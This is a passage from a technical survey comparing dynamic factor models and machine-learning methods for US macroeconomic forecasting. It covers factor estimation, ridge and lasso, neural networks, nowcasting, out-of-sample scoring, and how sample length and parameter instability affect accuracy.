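# Dynamic Factor Models and Machine Learning in Macroeconomic Forecasting, in Stable and Turbulent Times

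## Factor models, machine learning and how their forecasts are scored

Macroeconomic forecasting estimates future values of economy-wide figures such as the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the unemployment rate and inflation. Central banks use these forecasts to set interest rates, and finance ministries use them to plan budgets. Since the late 1990s, economists have had large collections of monthly and quarterly series to forecast from, and two broad ways of using them. Factor models compress many series into a few common movements, called factors. Machine-learning methods, such as random forests and neural networks, put fewer restrictions on how a predictor may affect the outcome, so they can pick up curves, thresholds and interactions that a straight-line model leaves out. The two approaches overlap, since a forecaster can feed factors into a neural network, and economists disagree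 about when the extra flexibility improves forecasts.

Both have to work with many indicators and not much history. Most US research uses FRED-MD, a free monthly data set from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) introduced it with 134 series starting in January 1959, covering output, jobs, housing, orders and inventories, money and credit, interest and exchange rates, prices and the stock market. It has no GDP, because the US publishes GDP quarterly, so McCracken and Ng later added a quarterly companion. *FRED-QD* (2021) describes its 248 series in 14 groups, including the national accounts. The August 2025 copies in *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks, cover 798 months and 266 quarters respectively.

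The usable dataset is often shorter. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), which estimates the trend in inflation with a neural network, uses the September 2026 edition of FRED-MD, with 122 indicators and 671 months. An ordinary regression that forecast inflation from each indicator's latest value and eleven earlier ones would have 1,464 coefficients to estimate from those 671 months. It could fit the past perfectly and still forecast terribly, because it would fit the noise along with the signal. Every method below is a way to avoid this problem.

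Forecasters first convert the levels of many economic series into growth rates or changes, because the levels trend upwards and most of these methods assume that a series keeps roughly the same average and variability over time. Both databases suggest a transformation for each series, but their suggestions can differ. *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (2025) notes that FRED-MD recommends the logarithm of housing starts, while FRED-QD recommends the change in that logarithm.

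### The factor model and its two uses

A factor is an unobserved common movement that many economic series share. When a recession begins, payrolls shrink, factories cut output and builders start fewer houses at about the same time, and one number per month can stand in for much of that. The dynamic factor model has two equations:

$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + u_t$$

$$F_t = A F_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the list of all $N$ series at date $t$, each rescaled to have mean zero and the same variance. $F_t$ is a much shorter list of $r$ factors. $\Lambda$ is a table with a row for each series and a column for each factor. Each entry is a loading, which measures how strongly one series moves with one factor. The idiosyncratic part, $u_t$, is whatever the factors leave unexplained, such as the effect of a strike in one industry or a measurement error. In the second equation, the law of motion, the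 matrix $A$ determines how this month's factors depend on last month's, and $v_t$ holds the new shocks. With 122 series and five factors, the 610 loadings and 25 numbers in $A$ have to account for 7,381 pairwise correlations.

Mosley, Chan and Gibberd (2023) explain in *sparseDFM* that in the strict version of the model, the idiosyncratic parts are uncorrelated with one another, so two series can move together only through the factors. The "approximate" version allows some correlation between the idiosyncratic parts, but needs many series before the estimated factors are reliable.

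The first equation also ties each series to the factors of the same month, but it can still capture delayed responses. If factories respond to a shock one month late, last month's shock can be included as an additional factor. However, no finite list of factors can exactly reproduce the effects of a single shock that fades at a different rate in every series, an example given by Forni, Giovannelli and colleagues (2016) in *Dynamic Factor model with infinite dimensional factor space*. They compare a more general model, which allows for this pattern, with two of the usual kind.

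Stock and Watson (2016), whose earlier work made factor forecasting popular, divide the methods for estimating dynamic factor models into nonparametric methods, chiefly principal components, and parametric methods, which use the state-space form.

Principal components require only the first equation. The first component is the weighted average of the series that accounts for as much of their total variance as possible; the second does the same for what remains, and so on. This is equivalent to choosing $\Lambda$ and $F_t$ together to minimize the sum of squared leftovers $u_t$. Because the calculation requires complete data, McCracken and Ng fill each gap with the series' average, estimate the factors, replace the filled-in value with the one the factors imply, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

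The forecast then comes from a second step, a linear regression:

$$y_{t+h} = c + \sum_{j=0}^{p} \rho_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{j=0}^{q} \beta_j F_{t-j} + e_{t+h}$$

The target $y$ might be the average monthly growth of industrial production over the next $h$ months, where $h$ is the forecast horizon. The constant is $c$, and $e_{t+h}$ is the forecast error. The first sum puts a weight $\rho_j$ on the target's latest value and on each of $p$ earlier ones. The second does the same for the factors and $q$ earlier values of them, with each $\beta_j$ holding one weight per factor. With three values of the target and two of each of five factors, the regression has 14 coefficients, compared with 1,464 in the naive one. If every $\beta_j$ is zero, the factors drop out and the regression becomes an autoregression (AR), which uses only the target's own past and is the usual benchmark. The forecast is "direct",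 meaning that for a twelve-month horizon the forecaster fits a separate regression of outcomes on what was known twelve months before, instead of rolling a one-month forecast forward twelve times.

Many papers call this procedure a dynamic factor model, but "factor-augmented regression" is more accurate because the procedure does not use the law of motion. Barigozzi, Fresoli and Ruiz (2026), in *Mean Square Errors of factors extracted using principal components, linear projections*, point out that principal components implicitly treat each month's factors as fixed unknown numbers, so the estimate of June's factor does not draw on May's factor. The target also plays no part in ordering the components, so a component can explain much of the variation in the predictors but none of the variation in inflation.

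The state-space form keeps both equations and estimates the factors with the Kalman filter. The filter predicts this month's factors from last month's factors and the matrix $A$, then uses the loadings to predict every series. When a figure comes out, the difference between the figure and its prediction is called "news". The filter adjusts its estimates of the factors in proportion to the news, and by more if the series has a strong loading and little noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.4% growth in retail sales, the figure is 0.1%, and the model's weight on retail sales news is 0.5. The estimate of GDP growth then falls by 0.15 percentage points. A figure that hasn't come out yet causes no correction.

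That last property is why central banks like the method. Official statistics arrive at different times, so the latest rows of any data set have missing values, a pattern forecasters call the ragged edge. In the July 2019 edition of FRED-QD, 41 series had no value for the second quarter. That number fell to 18 in the August edition and zero in September. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, show how the filter handles these gaps, and how it can combine monthly and quarterly data by treating quarterly GDP as a monthly series with most values missing. Quarterly growth is then approximately a weighted sum of five monthly growth rates, with weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1.

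There are two common ways to estimate the loadings and the matrix $A$. In the two-step method, principal components from the months with complete data give first estimates, and the Kalman filter (with a backward pass called the smoother) then re-estimates the factors from all the available data. Maximum likelihood alternates between re-estimating the loadings from the new factors and the factors from the new loadings until the estimates stop changing.

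The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses a factor model to produce its nowcast, an estimate of the current quarter made before official figures appear. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of 35 series. All of them load on one global factor, and subsets also load on factors for surveys, prices, the labour market and the pandemic. The staff update the nowcast every Friday. On 20 January 2023, for instance, the estimate for that quarter fell because retail sales and industrial production were lower than the model had predicted.

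### How the machine-learning methods produce a forecast

Penalised regression keeps the straight-line form and makes large coefficients costly. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients $\beta_k$ that minimise the sum of squared errors; a penalised one minimises

$$\sum_t (y_{t+h} - Z_t\beta)^2 + \lambda \sum_k \left( \alpha|\beta_k| + (1-\alpha)\beta_k^2 \right)$$

where $Z_t$ is the list of predictors. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary regression, and as $\lambda$ grows the coefficients shrink until the forecast is just the historical average. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ridge and $\alpha = 1$ gives lasso, with mixtures called the elastic net in between. When the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, ridge multiplies every coefficient by the same fraction, so all of them survive. Lasso subtracts a fixed amount from each and stops at zero, so the weak ones disappear.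 Real economic series are strongly correlated, and there lasso may keep one of several near-duplicates for no very good reason.

Tree methods don't assume a linear relationship between the predictors and the outcome. A regression tree splits past months into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions (was the first factor below −1? was unemployment rising?), and its forecast is the average outcome in the group that the current month falls into. A single tree is unstable, since changing a few data points can alter the first split and every split beneath it. A random forest therefore averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a random resample of the past and restricted at every split to a random subset of predictors. Boosting instead adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Because a random forest averages past outcomes, it cannot forecast a growth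 rate lower than any in its training data, however bad the indicators are.

Kernel ridge regression forecasts by resemblance. The method compares the current month's predictors $Z_t$ with those of every past month $Z_i$ and computes a similarity, usually

$$K(Z_i, Z_t) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Z_i - Z_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical months, about 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$ and about 0.01 at three times that. The forecast is a sum of these similarities, each multiplied by a weight that the method has learned from the past under a ridge penalty. The result is a smooth curve through the data, and the forecaster never has to write out the squares and products that a curved regression would need. If the current month resembles nothing in the sample, all the similarities are close to zero and the forecast drifts back to a constant. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues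 (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, apply the method to factors and lags of the target instead of the raw series. Their version is thus a factor-augmented regression with a bend in it.

A neural network passes the predictors through layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer combines the results into a forecast. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, use a function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a number between 0 and 1. When that number is 1, the whole network is a linear model, which makes the two easy to compare. Training starts from provisional weights and adjusts them in small steps, over many passes through the data, to reduce the error. Even a small network, with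 one layer of eight units and 130 predictors, has 1,057 weights and constants. This is more than the number of months in the sample, so Chi and colleagues add a ridge penalty here as well.

### Replaying history

The standard way to compare such models is the pseudo-out-of-sample test, in which each forecast uses only data from earlier dates. The researcher fits every model on data up to, say, January 1980, records the forecasts, then moves forward a month and repeats the process. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do this from 1980 to 2017, which gives 456 target months at each of five horizons between one month and two years. A model that forecasts a year ahead can train only on predictors at least a year old, because the outcomes that go with more recent ones haven't happened yet.

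At each step the researcher has to decide how much past data to use. An expanding window keeps all of it, so later forecasts rest on more data. A rolling window has a fixed length, such as the ten years used by Forni and colleagues, and drops the oldest months as new ones come in. Rolling windows suit an economy whose relationships change, while expanding windows suit models that need a lot of data, usually the flexible ones. The choice of window can therefore tilt a comparison towards one family of models.

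Training doesn't determine some settings, such as the strength of the penalty, the number of layers or the number of factors. For simpler models, forecasters can choose them with a formula that trades fit against the number of coefficients. Otherwise they usually use validation, which means trying many settings and keeping the one that forecasts best on data held back from training. The chosen setting's score on that data is biased upward, since it won partly by luck, so a fair test needs a third stretch of data. Chi and colleagues choose their settings on forecasts for 1980 to 1999 and score them on the years from 2000. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues choose theirs again every two years, using only the data available at the time. One of their two methods holds back the most recent 25% of that data. The other, five-fold cross-validation, cuts the data into five parts and holds back each in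 turn, which uses the history more fully but is strictly valid only if a model's errors aren't correlated over time.

The test is called "pseudo" because it usually replays the past using today's data. Statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes by a lot. The first official estimate of US growth in the third quarter of 2022 was 2.6% at an annual rate, and the third estimate was 3.2%. A forecaster at the time had the unrevised numbers, with gaps at the ragged edge. Chi and colleagues say that their exercise leaves out both revisions and staggered releases. A more demanding test uses vintages, which are data sets as they stood on a given date. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page archives them from August 1999 for the monthly data and May 2018 for the quarterly. The list of series also changes between vintages, and *MACROCAST* (2026) counts 112 series in the first monthly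 vintage and 126 in December 2024. With vintages, the researcher must also choose which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. *MACROCAST* uses the release about six months after the target month, while Almuzara and colleagues report scores against both the first and the third official estimates of GDP.

The most common score is the relative RMSE. To get it, square each forecast error, average the squares, take the square root, and divide by the same figure for a benchmark. Below 1 means more accurate than the benchmark. Here is an invented example, with growth in per cent:

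| Quarter | Actual growth | AR forecast | AR error | Model forecast | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −4.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |

The AR's squared errors average 6.44, so its RMSE is 2.54. The model's squared errors average 4.75, so its RMSE is 2.18. The relative RMSE is 2.18 / 2.54 = 0.86, and a paper would report that the model beat the benchmark by 14%. Some papers skip the square root and would report 0.74 instead. The model's errors were twice as large as the AR's in the three ordinary quarters, but squaring gives the one bad quarter so much weight that it alone decides the result.

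The choice of benchmark also matters, because a ratio of 0.9 against a poor benchmark may be less impressive than 0.98 against a good one. Besides the AR, many studies use the no-change forecast, which sets the next value equal to the last one, and some use a factor-augmented regression.

A ratio below 1 can also be due to luck, which economists check with the Diebold–Mariano test. For each date, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's, then tests whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would easily produce. In the invented example, the differences are −0.75 three times and then +9. Their average is 1.69 and its standard error is about 2.4, so the model's 14% advantage is not statistically significant. Four quarters are too few for the test in practice, but a long sample with two or three deep recessions has a milder form of the same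 problem. At longer horizons the standard error needs a correction, because year-ahead forecasts made a month apart have eleven months in common and their errors tend to be correlated.

A study that tests fifty models will find a few that pass by chance. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore also compute a model confidence set, the group of models whose accuracy can't be statistically distinguished from that of the best one. They also use a fluctuation test, which tracks the difference in accuracy between two models over time and can show when one has an advantage only in some periods.

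### What counts as turbulence

If a single quarter can reverse a ranking, it makes sense to score calm and turbulent periods separately. However, there is no agreed way to tell them apart.

The most common choice for the United States is the list of recessions kept by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation whose committee dates the peaks and troughs of economic activity. These dates are public, and forecasters can't adjust them to suit their models. But the committee announces them well after the event, so they are much more useful for scoring past forecasts than for deciding which model to trust today. The sample is also small, since the 456 months from 1980 to 2017 include only 56 recession months on the usual count, from five recessions.

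Goulet Coulombe and colleagues count a forecast as a recession forecast if the month being forecast falls in a recession. A one-year-ahead forecast for March 2008 therefore counts, even though the forecaster made it in March 2007, before the recession had started. This measures how well a model anticipates a downturn, whereas sorting by the date the forecast was made would measure how well it forecasts during one.

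Other studies use an index. The best-known index of macroeconomic uncertainty, which Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng published in 2015, draws on 132 macroeconomic and 147 financial series and measures the size of the unpredictable part of their movements. Indices of financial stress rise when credit becomes scarce or expensive. Because an index varies by degree, researchers can relate a model's accuracy to the level of the index without choosing a cutoff between stable and turbulent periods. However, the uncertainty index is high when the economy is hard to forecast, so a finding that models make larger errors at such times would be close to true by construction.

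A third approach is to name the episodes. Forni and colleagues distinguish the Great Moderation, the calm decades that began in the mid-1980s, from the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. Almuzara and colleagues separate a pre-pandemic period (2006 to 2019) from a post-pandemic one that starts in the last quarter of 2020, and exclude the second and third quarters of 2020 from the averages. The exclusion is defensible because growth of −33% followed by +33% would dominate the averages, but it also removes the most turbulent observations in the sample from a measure of performance. Attolico's (2025) review of the field, *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, contrasts stable with turbulent phases throughout but gives no dates or threshold to define them.

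The first half of 2022 shows how much these definitions can differ. US inflation was at its highest in forty years and official estimates showed GDP shrinking for two quarters in a row, but the NBER declared no recession. A study that uses NBER dates therefore classifies those months as expansion, along with the quiet years of the mid-1990s. That may be about right for a model of unemployment, but for a model of inflation it counts one of the hardest periods to forecast in decades as stable.

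## Why a few factors can be enough

A forecast error has three parts, which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues separate as follows:

$$\text{forecast error} = \underbrace{(g^* - g)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(g - \hat g)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{e_{t+h}}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

Here $g^*$ is the true relationship between the predictors $Z_t$ and the target, $g$ is the closest approximation to it that the chosen kind of model allows, and $\hat g$ is the version the forecaster estimates. Approximation error is large when the model is too rigid, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Estimation error is large when there is too little data to estimate the coefficients precisely. The last term is the part of the target that no model can predict from $Z_t$.

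Factor models and penalised regressions are meant to reduce estimation error, whereas nonlinear methods are meant to reduce approximation error. In an ordinary regression with $k$ coefficients and $T$ observations, estimation error raises the expected squared error by roughly $k/T$ of the noise variance, and by more once $k$ is a sizeable fraction of $T$. With 671 months of data, the increase is about 2% for the 14 coefficients of the factor-augmented regression described earlier, and at least 18% for a regression with one coefficient for each of 122 indicators. Replacing the indicators with five factors therefore improves the forecast unless the discarded detail would have reduced the error by more than this difference.

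Whether a few factors are enough depends on four conditions, any of which could fail. It must be possible to estimate the factors from the data, the factors must contain the information that matters for the target variable, the target must respond to them roughly linearly, and these relationships must remain stable over time.

### Averaging away the noise

Suppose one factor drives every series, all the loadings equal 1, and each series adds independent noise with variance 1. Any single series is a poor measure of the factor. But the average of 100 series equals the factor plus the average of 100 noise terms, and that average noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

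The same thing happens with several factors and unequal loadings. If the forecaster knew the loadings, a regression of June's figures on them would estimate June's factors with an error of

$$\hat F_t - F_t = \left(\frac{\Lambda'\Lambda}{N}\right)^{-1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Lambda_i' u_{it}$$

where $\Lambda_i$ holds the loadings of series $i$. The sum is an average of the idiosyncratic parts, weighted by the loadings, and it goes to zero as $N$ grows. If the forecaster instead knew the factors, regressing each series on them over time would give the loadings, with an error that shrinks as $T$ grows. In reality both are unknown, and principal components estimate them together, so the method needs many series and many dates.

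Stock and Watson proved in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002) that as $N$ and $T$ both grow, at any relative speed, the estimated factors converge to the true ones, apart from their sign. The forecast also converges to the forecast based on the true factors and coefficients. The proof assumes that the target depends linearly on the factors and that the factors have no stochastic trends. Very persistent data can produce spurious factors.

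The noises don't have to be independent. Several measures of the money supply, for example, will move together even after the factors are accounted for, but near-duplicates just add less information. If 100 series fall into 20 groups of five, and the series within each group have the same noise, the 100 series are as informative as 20 series with independent noises. The argument fails when correlation persists across the whole data set. With an average correlation of 0.05 between all pairs of noises, the error variance in the simple example never falls below 0.05, however many series the forecaster adds. This is a reason to select series carefully. Stock and Watson (2009), in *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, had 144 quarterly US series but estimated the factors from 109 of them. They left out higher-level totals whose components were already in the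 data, because a total and its components share their noise.

### Pervasive factors, weak factors and how many to keep

Averaging helps only if the factor remains in the average. Stock and Watson therefore assume that each factor is pervasive, meaning that it accounts for a non-negligible share of the average variance of the series, however many series there are. The business cycle is probably pervasive, but a factor that moves only ten housing series is not, because its share shrinks towards zero as the data set grows, say from 100 series to 1,000.

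A weak factor barely stands out from the noise. Principal components rank patterns by variance, so a weak factor can be mixed with, or ranked below, a chance pattern in the noise. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, allow the noise to have common patterns and bound the gap between the best linear forecast from $N$ series and the best forecast from the true factors. If the noise is only weakly correlated across series, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of series halves it. If the variance of the strongest pattern in the noise grows like $\sqrt{N}$, the bound shrinks like $1/N^{1/4}$, and quadrupling the number of series cuts it by only 29%.

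The variances of the components may also fade gradually, with no clean gap between factors and noise. Carrasco and Rossi (2016), in *In-sample inference and forecasting in misspecified factor models*, derive convergence rates for this "ill-posed" case as well as for the factor model. They cover principal components, ridge and two other methods, and propose choosing the number of components or the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

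That choice matters a lot. Too few factors leave approximation error, and too many bring back estimation error. De Mol and colleagues forecast US industrial production and consumer price inflation a year ahead, from 131 monthly series, over 1971 to 2002. They regressed each target on principal components alone, without its own past, using the latest ten years of data each time. The benchmark was a random walk with drift, which extends the average change of the recent past. The ratios below are of mean squared errors, so the relative RMSE is their square root:

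| Components kept | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.56 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.69 |

One component is too few to forecast industrial production well, but for inflation it does nearly as well as any other number. With 75 components, the regression estimates 75 coefficients from about 108 usable months, and the forecasts are much worse than the benchmark.

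Almost all of the advantage in these averages, however, comes from 1971 to 1984. From 1985 to 2002, the regressions with three to ten components forecast both targets less accurately than the benchmark, with ratios of 1.13 to 1.16 for industrial production and 1.28 to 1.71 for inflation. So even a good summary of the predictors may be of little use when the predictors hold little information about the target.

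Formal criteria don't settle the number of factors either. The best-known ones, which Bai and Ng proposed in 2002, add a penalty for each factor to a measure of the unexplained variation, and they differ in the size of the penalty. Stock and Watson applied three of them to the 109 quarterly series and got four, two and ten factors. They learned more by splitting the sample at 1984 and comparing the factors from each part with those from the whole sample. For the third factor, the squared correlation was above 0.9 in both parts. This suggests at least three factors, because if there were only two, the third from each part would be noise and only weakly correlated with the whole-sample factors.

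Keeping a few too many factors may harm a forecast. The 2002 proof shows that the surplus factors shrink towards zero, but a regression can undo the shrinking by giving a tiny factor a huge coefficient. The part of the proof about forecasts also assumes that the number of factors is correct.

### Why ridge regression gives nearly the same forecast

Ridge regression avoids this decision. It never estimates a factor and gives every predictor a coefficient, so it looks like a quite different approach. De Mol and colleagues show that it isn't. Ordinary regression, regression on principal components and ridge all produce a forecast of the form

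$$\hat y_{T+h} = \sum_i w_i\, a_i\, \hat f_{i,T}$$

where $\hat f_{i,T}$ is the latest value of component $i$, rescaled to have variance 1, and $a_i$ is the coefficient from an ordinary regression of the target on that component. The methods differ only in the weights $w_i$. Ordinary regression sets them all to 1. Principal components set the first $r$ to 1 and the rest to 0. Ridge sets

$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{d_i + \lambda/T}$$

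where $d_i$ is the variance of the component before rescaling, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $T$ is the number of observations. A component with a variance far above $\lambda/T$ keeps nearly all of its weight, and one with a variance far below it loses nearly all.

One of the best penalties for industrial production was $\lambda = 292$. With 108 usable months, that makes $\lambda/T$ about 2.7. The variances in this table are invented:

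| Variance of the component | Ordinary regression | Principal components, three kept | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |

Ridge is thus a version of principal components with a gradual cutoff. If the predictors move together closely, a few components have very large variances and the rest have small ones, leaving few components with intermediate variances, which the two methods treat differently.

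Adding more series makes the agreement closer. Doubling the number of series roughly doubles the variance of a pervasive factor but barely changes the variance of the noise. If the forecaster doubles the penalty too, a component whose variance rises from 40 to 80 keeps its weight of 0.94, while the weight on a noise component with variance 1 falls from 0.27 to 0.16. The penalty has to grow because each coefficient should shrink as more series share the same information. De Mol and colleagues prove that with a suitable penalty the ridge forecast also converges to the forecast from the true factors. The convergence rate they guarantee is slower than the one for principal components, but they make weaker assumptions about the noise.

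In their test, the ridge forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the forecasts from ten principal components when the penalty was near its best value. Both the correlation and the accuracy were much lower when the penalty was very weak or very strong. The best ratios for ridge, 0.56 for industrial production and 0.62 for inflation, were close to the best for principal components. Both methods also failed after 1985. In a later comparison covering 1980 to 2017, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also found that ridge, lasso and the elastic net did not improve on the factor-augmented regression.

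Principal components and ridge both do badly when the target follows a component with a small variance. Their weights depend only on the variance of the predictors, so principal components discard that component and ridge shrinks it to almost nothing, however well it predicts.

### A few predictors or many

Lasso chooses predictors for the particular target, so it should have an advantage in that situation. It could also beat the factors if a few series held all the useful information. But in the same test it did no better overall, with best ratios of 0.60 and 0.59 using about ten predictors. It also picked different series at the end of the test than at the beginning. De Mol and colleagues attribute this to the series moving so closely together that a small change in the data can make lasso swap one near-duplicate for another.

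Economists call a model sparse if only a few predictors have non-zero coefficients, and dense if many predictors matter a little. Lasso assumes sparsity, so it can't show which kind of model suits the data better. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) uses a model that allows both. Each coefficient is non-zero with probability $q$, and the non-zero ones come from a normal distribution whose variance sets the amount of shrinkage. The paper gives $q$ a uniform prior between 0 and 1 and estimates it jointly with the shrinkage, so a good fit can come from a few large coefficients or from many small ones.

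They applied it to six well-known data sets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. Only one, on murder rates in US states, was clearly sparse. For monthly growth in US industrial production, with 130 predictors and 659 months, the most likely $q$ was about 0.23, which corresponds to 30 predictors. But the data didn't identify which 30, and nearly every predictor appeared in some of the well-fitting models. The best forecast was an average over many selections of predictors, and it beat sparse models out of sample in all six applications.

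Giannone and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 predictors and 200 observations. When all 100 predictors mattered, lasso discarded most of them because each had a small effect, even though their joint effect was substantial. Their own method usually recovered the true share of relevant predictors. When the predictors explained only 5% of the variance, it tended to find too much sparsity, so this error doesn't explain their main result. More worryingly, the method can wrongly indicate a dense model when only a few series matter but many irrelevant ones are correlated with them, which may well be true of macroeconomic data.

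Fava and Lopes re-ran the analysis behind this result in *The illusion of the illusion of sparsity* and found that the pattern of sparsity changes with the assumed distribution of the non-zero coefficients. Calling the economy dense is therefore probably too strong. The safer conclusion is that the data rarely justify relying on a few selected series. That is enough to support factors, which use every series but need only a few coefficients. A model in which only the first principal component matters is sparse in factors and dense in series, so sparsity and density can coexist.

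### When the target responds nonlinearly

Factors can summarise the predictors well even if the target doesn't respond to them linearly. If unemployment jumps when the first factor is very negative and hardly moves otherwise, a linear regression on that factor would forecast too small a jump in a slump, even if the factor were estimated perfectly. Adding more factors wouldn't fix this, because the problem is approximation error in the second step.

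A forecaster could instead drop the factors and let a flexible method learn the curve from all the series. Fan and Gu (2022), in *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression*, explain why this is so hard. For a general smooth function of $p$ predictors, the best guaranteed rate at which the mean squared error can fall with $n$ observations is

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+p)}$$

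where $\beta$ measures how smooth the function is. Take $\beta = 2$, which roughly means that the slope changes only gradually. To halve the error, the forecaster needs 2.4 times as much data with one predictor and 4.8 times as much with five. With 122 predictors it takes about three billion times as much.

Neural networks can partly avoid this "curse of dimensionality" if the true function is a chain of simple steps, each with few inputs. The rate then depends on the hardest step and not on $p$. But the formula also contains a constant, which Fan and Gu point out may grow with $p$, perhaps exponentially. With only a few hundred months of data, that growth could cancel the benefit.

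Fan and Gu first reduce the dimension, then fit a nonlinear function. They model the target as $m^*(F_t, u_{J,t})$, an unknown function of the factors and of the idiosyncratic parts of a few series $J$. If $m^*$ is linear and $J$ is empty, this is ordinary regression on principal components. The idiosyncratic parts matter because a single series sometimes carries useful information that it doesn't share with the rest, and the factors miss it. In their neural network, a first layer with fixed weights turns the series into factors, a second selects the few idiosyncratic parts, and the remaining layers learn $m^*$. They prove that this method achieves the best possible convergence rate, and that using moderately more factors than necessary does little harm.

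They also asked whether to train the factor weights together with the network, as machine-learning practice might suggest. Both their theory and experiments support estimating the weights beforehand, which takes only a small fraction of the data. With five factors and 122 series, joint training would mean estimating 610 more weights from the forecast errors.

The proofs assume independent observations, but consecutive months are dependent, so 671 of them carry less information than 671 independent observations would. Forecasters also can't tell from a convergence rate whether a curve is worth estimating at a given sample size, and the empirical results differ. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found substantial gains from nonlinearity, while Chi and colleagues found small ones for US unemployment a month ahead.

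### When the loadings shift

The loadings in the basic model never change, though nobody believes this of sixty years of data. Companies hold smaller inventories than they used to, central banks change how they set interest rates, and agencies redesign their surveys. Stock and Watson showed in 2002 that the factors can survive some of this. Let $\Lambda_{it}$ be the loadings of series $i$ at date $t$ and $\Lambda_{i0}$ their starting values. Then

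$$X_{it} = \Lambda_{i0}F_t + \left[\,u_{it} + (\Lambda_{it}-\Lambda_{i0})F_t\,\right]$$

The effect of the shift is now in the brackets with the noise. If the shifts are small and nearly independent across series, they average out as the noise does.

In the earlier example, 100 series have loadings of 1, so without noise their average is −2 in a bad month when the factor is −2. If each loading has moved up or down by 0.5 at random, the average is still −2, give or take 0.1. If every loading has fallen to 0.5, the average is −1, and a severe slump looks like a mild one. Adding more series doesn't help, because they all have the same error. A common shift can also change the pattern of the loadings. One factor with two sets of loadings then looks exactly like two factors, one active before the break and the other after it. Stock and Watson's proof explicitly excludes such "wholesale shifts",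 which they suggest treating as changes in the factors.

In their 2009 study, they tested 144 series for shifts in the loadings around 1984, near the start of the Great Moderation. They rejected stability at the 5% level for 41% of the series, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Even so, the factors estimated from the whole sample closely matched those estimated separately before and after 1984, as one would expect if the shifts were mostly independent of one another.

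The forecasting equations were much less stable. Stock and Watson regressed each series, four quarters ahead, on the factors and on recent values of its own idiosyncratic part. They rejected the hypothesis that the coefficients were stable for 84% of the series. This can happen even when the loadings are stable, because a forecast also depends on how long the factors' movements last. If the share of a factor's value that carries over from one quarter to the next drops from 90% to 70%, the share left after a year drops from 66% to 24%. The right coefficient then falls by nearly two-thirds, even though no loading has changed.

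For the years after 1984, keeping the whole-sample factors but re-estimating the forecasting coefficients on those years alone reduced the mean squared error by about 25% on average. Re-estimating the factors on the shorter sample as well then raised the error by about 7%, though part of that increase may come from using three factors instead of four. Both figures measure fit within the sample, which nearly always improves when coefficients are allowed to change, and a forecaster in 1990 could not have used factors estimated from data up to 2006. The results still support estimating factors on a long history and the forecasting coefficients on a more recent one.

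## How sample length, noise and persistent shocks shift the balance

Estimating the forecasting coefficients on recent data alone shortens the sample, and how much accuracy this loses depends on the model. Attolico's general rule is that with short samples, persistent shocks and high noise, even the most flexible methods can lose much of their advantage and end up only about as accurate as an AR or a no-change forecast. The rule is plausible, but it does not specify how short the sample must be, or how persistent the shocks and how high the noise. A few calculations give rough answers, and simulations and controlled experiments check them.

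### Sample length

Suppose the target depends linearly on $k$ predictors plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a forecaster estimates the coefficients by ordinary least squares from $T$ independent observations. The forecast error then has two unrelated parts: the new noise, and the errors in the coefficients multiplied by the new values of the predictors. If the predictors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected squared error is

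$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{T-k-1}\right)$$

This is the exact version of the $k/T$ rule used earlier. The denominator shrinks as $k$ grows because, with few observations per predictor, some combinations of predictors barely vary in the sample, and the regression has almost nothing from which to estimate their effects. The table gives the increase in squared error over a forecaster who knows the true coefficients:

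| Observations | 5 factors | 14 predictors | 130 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.8% | 22% | no unique solution |
| 240 | 2.1% | 6.2% | 119% |
| 480 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 37% |
| 800 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 19% |

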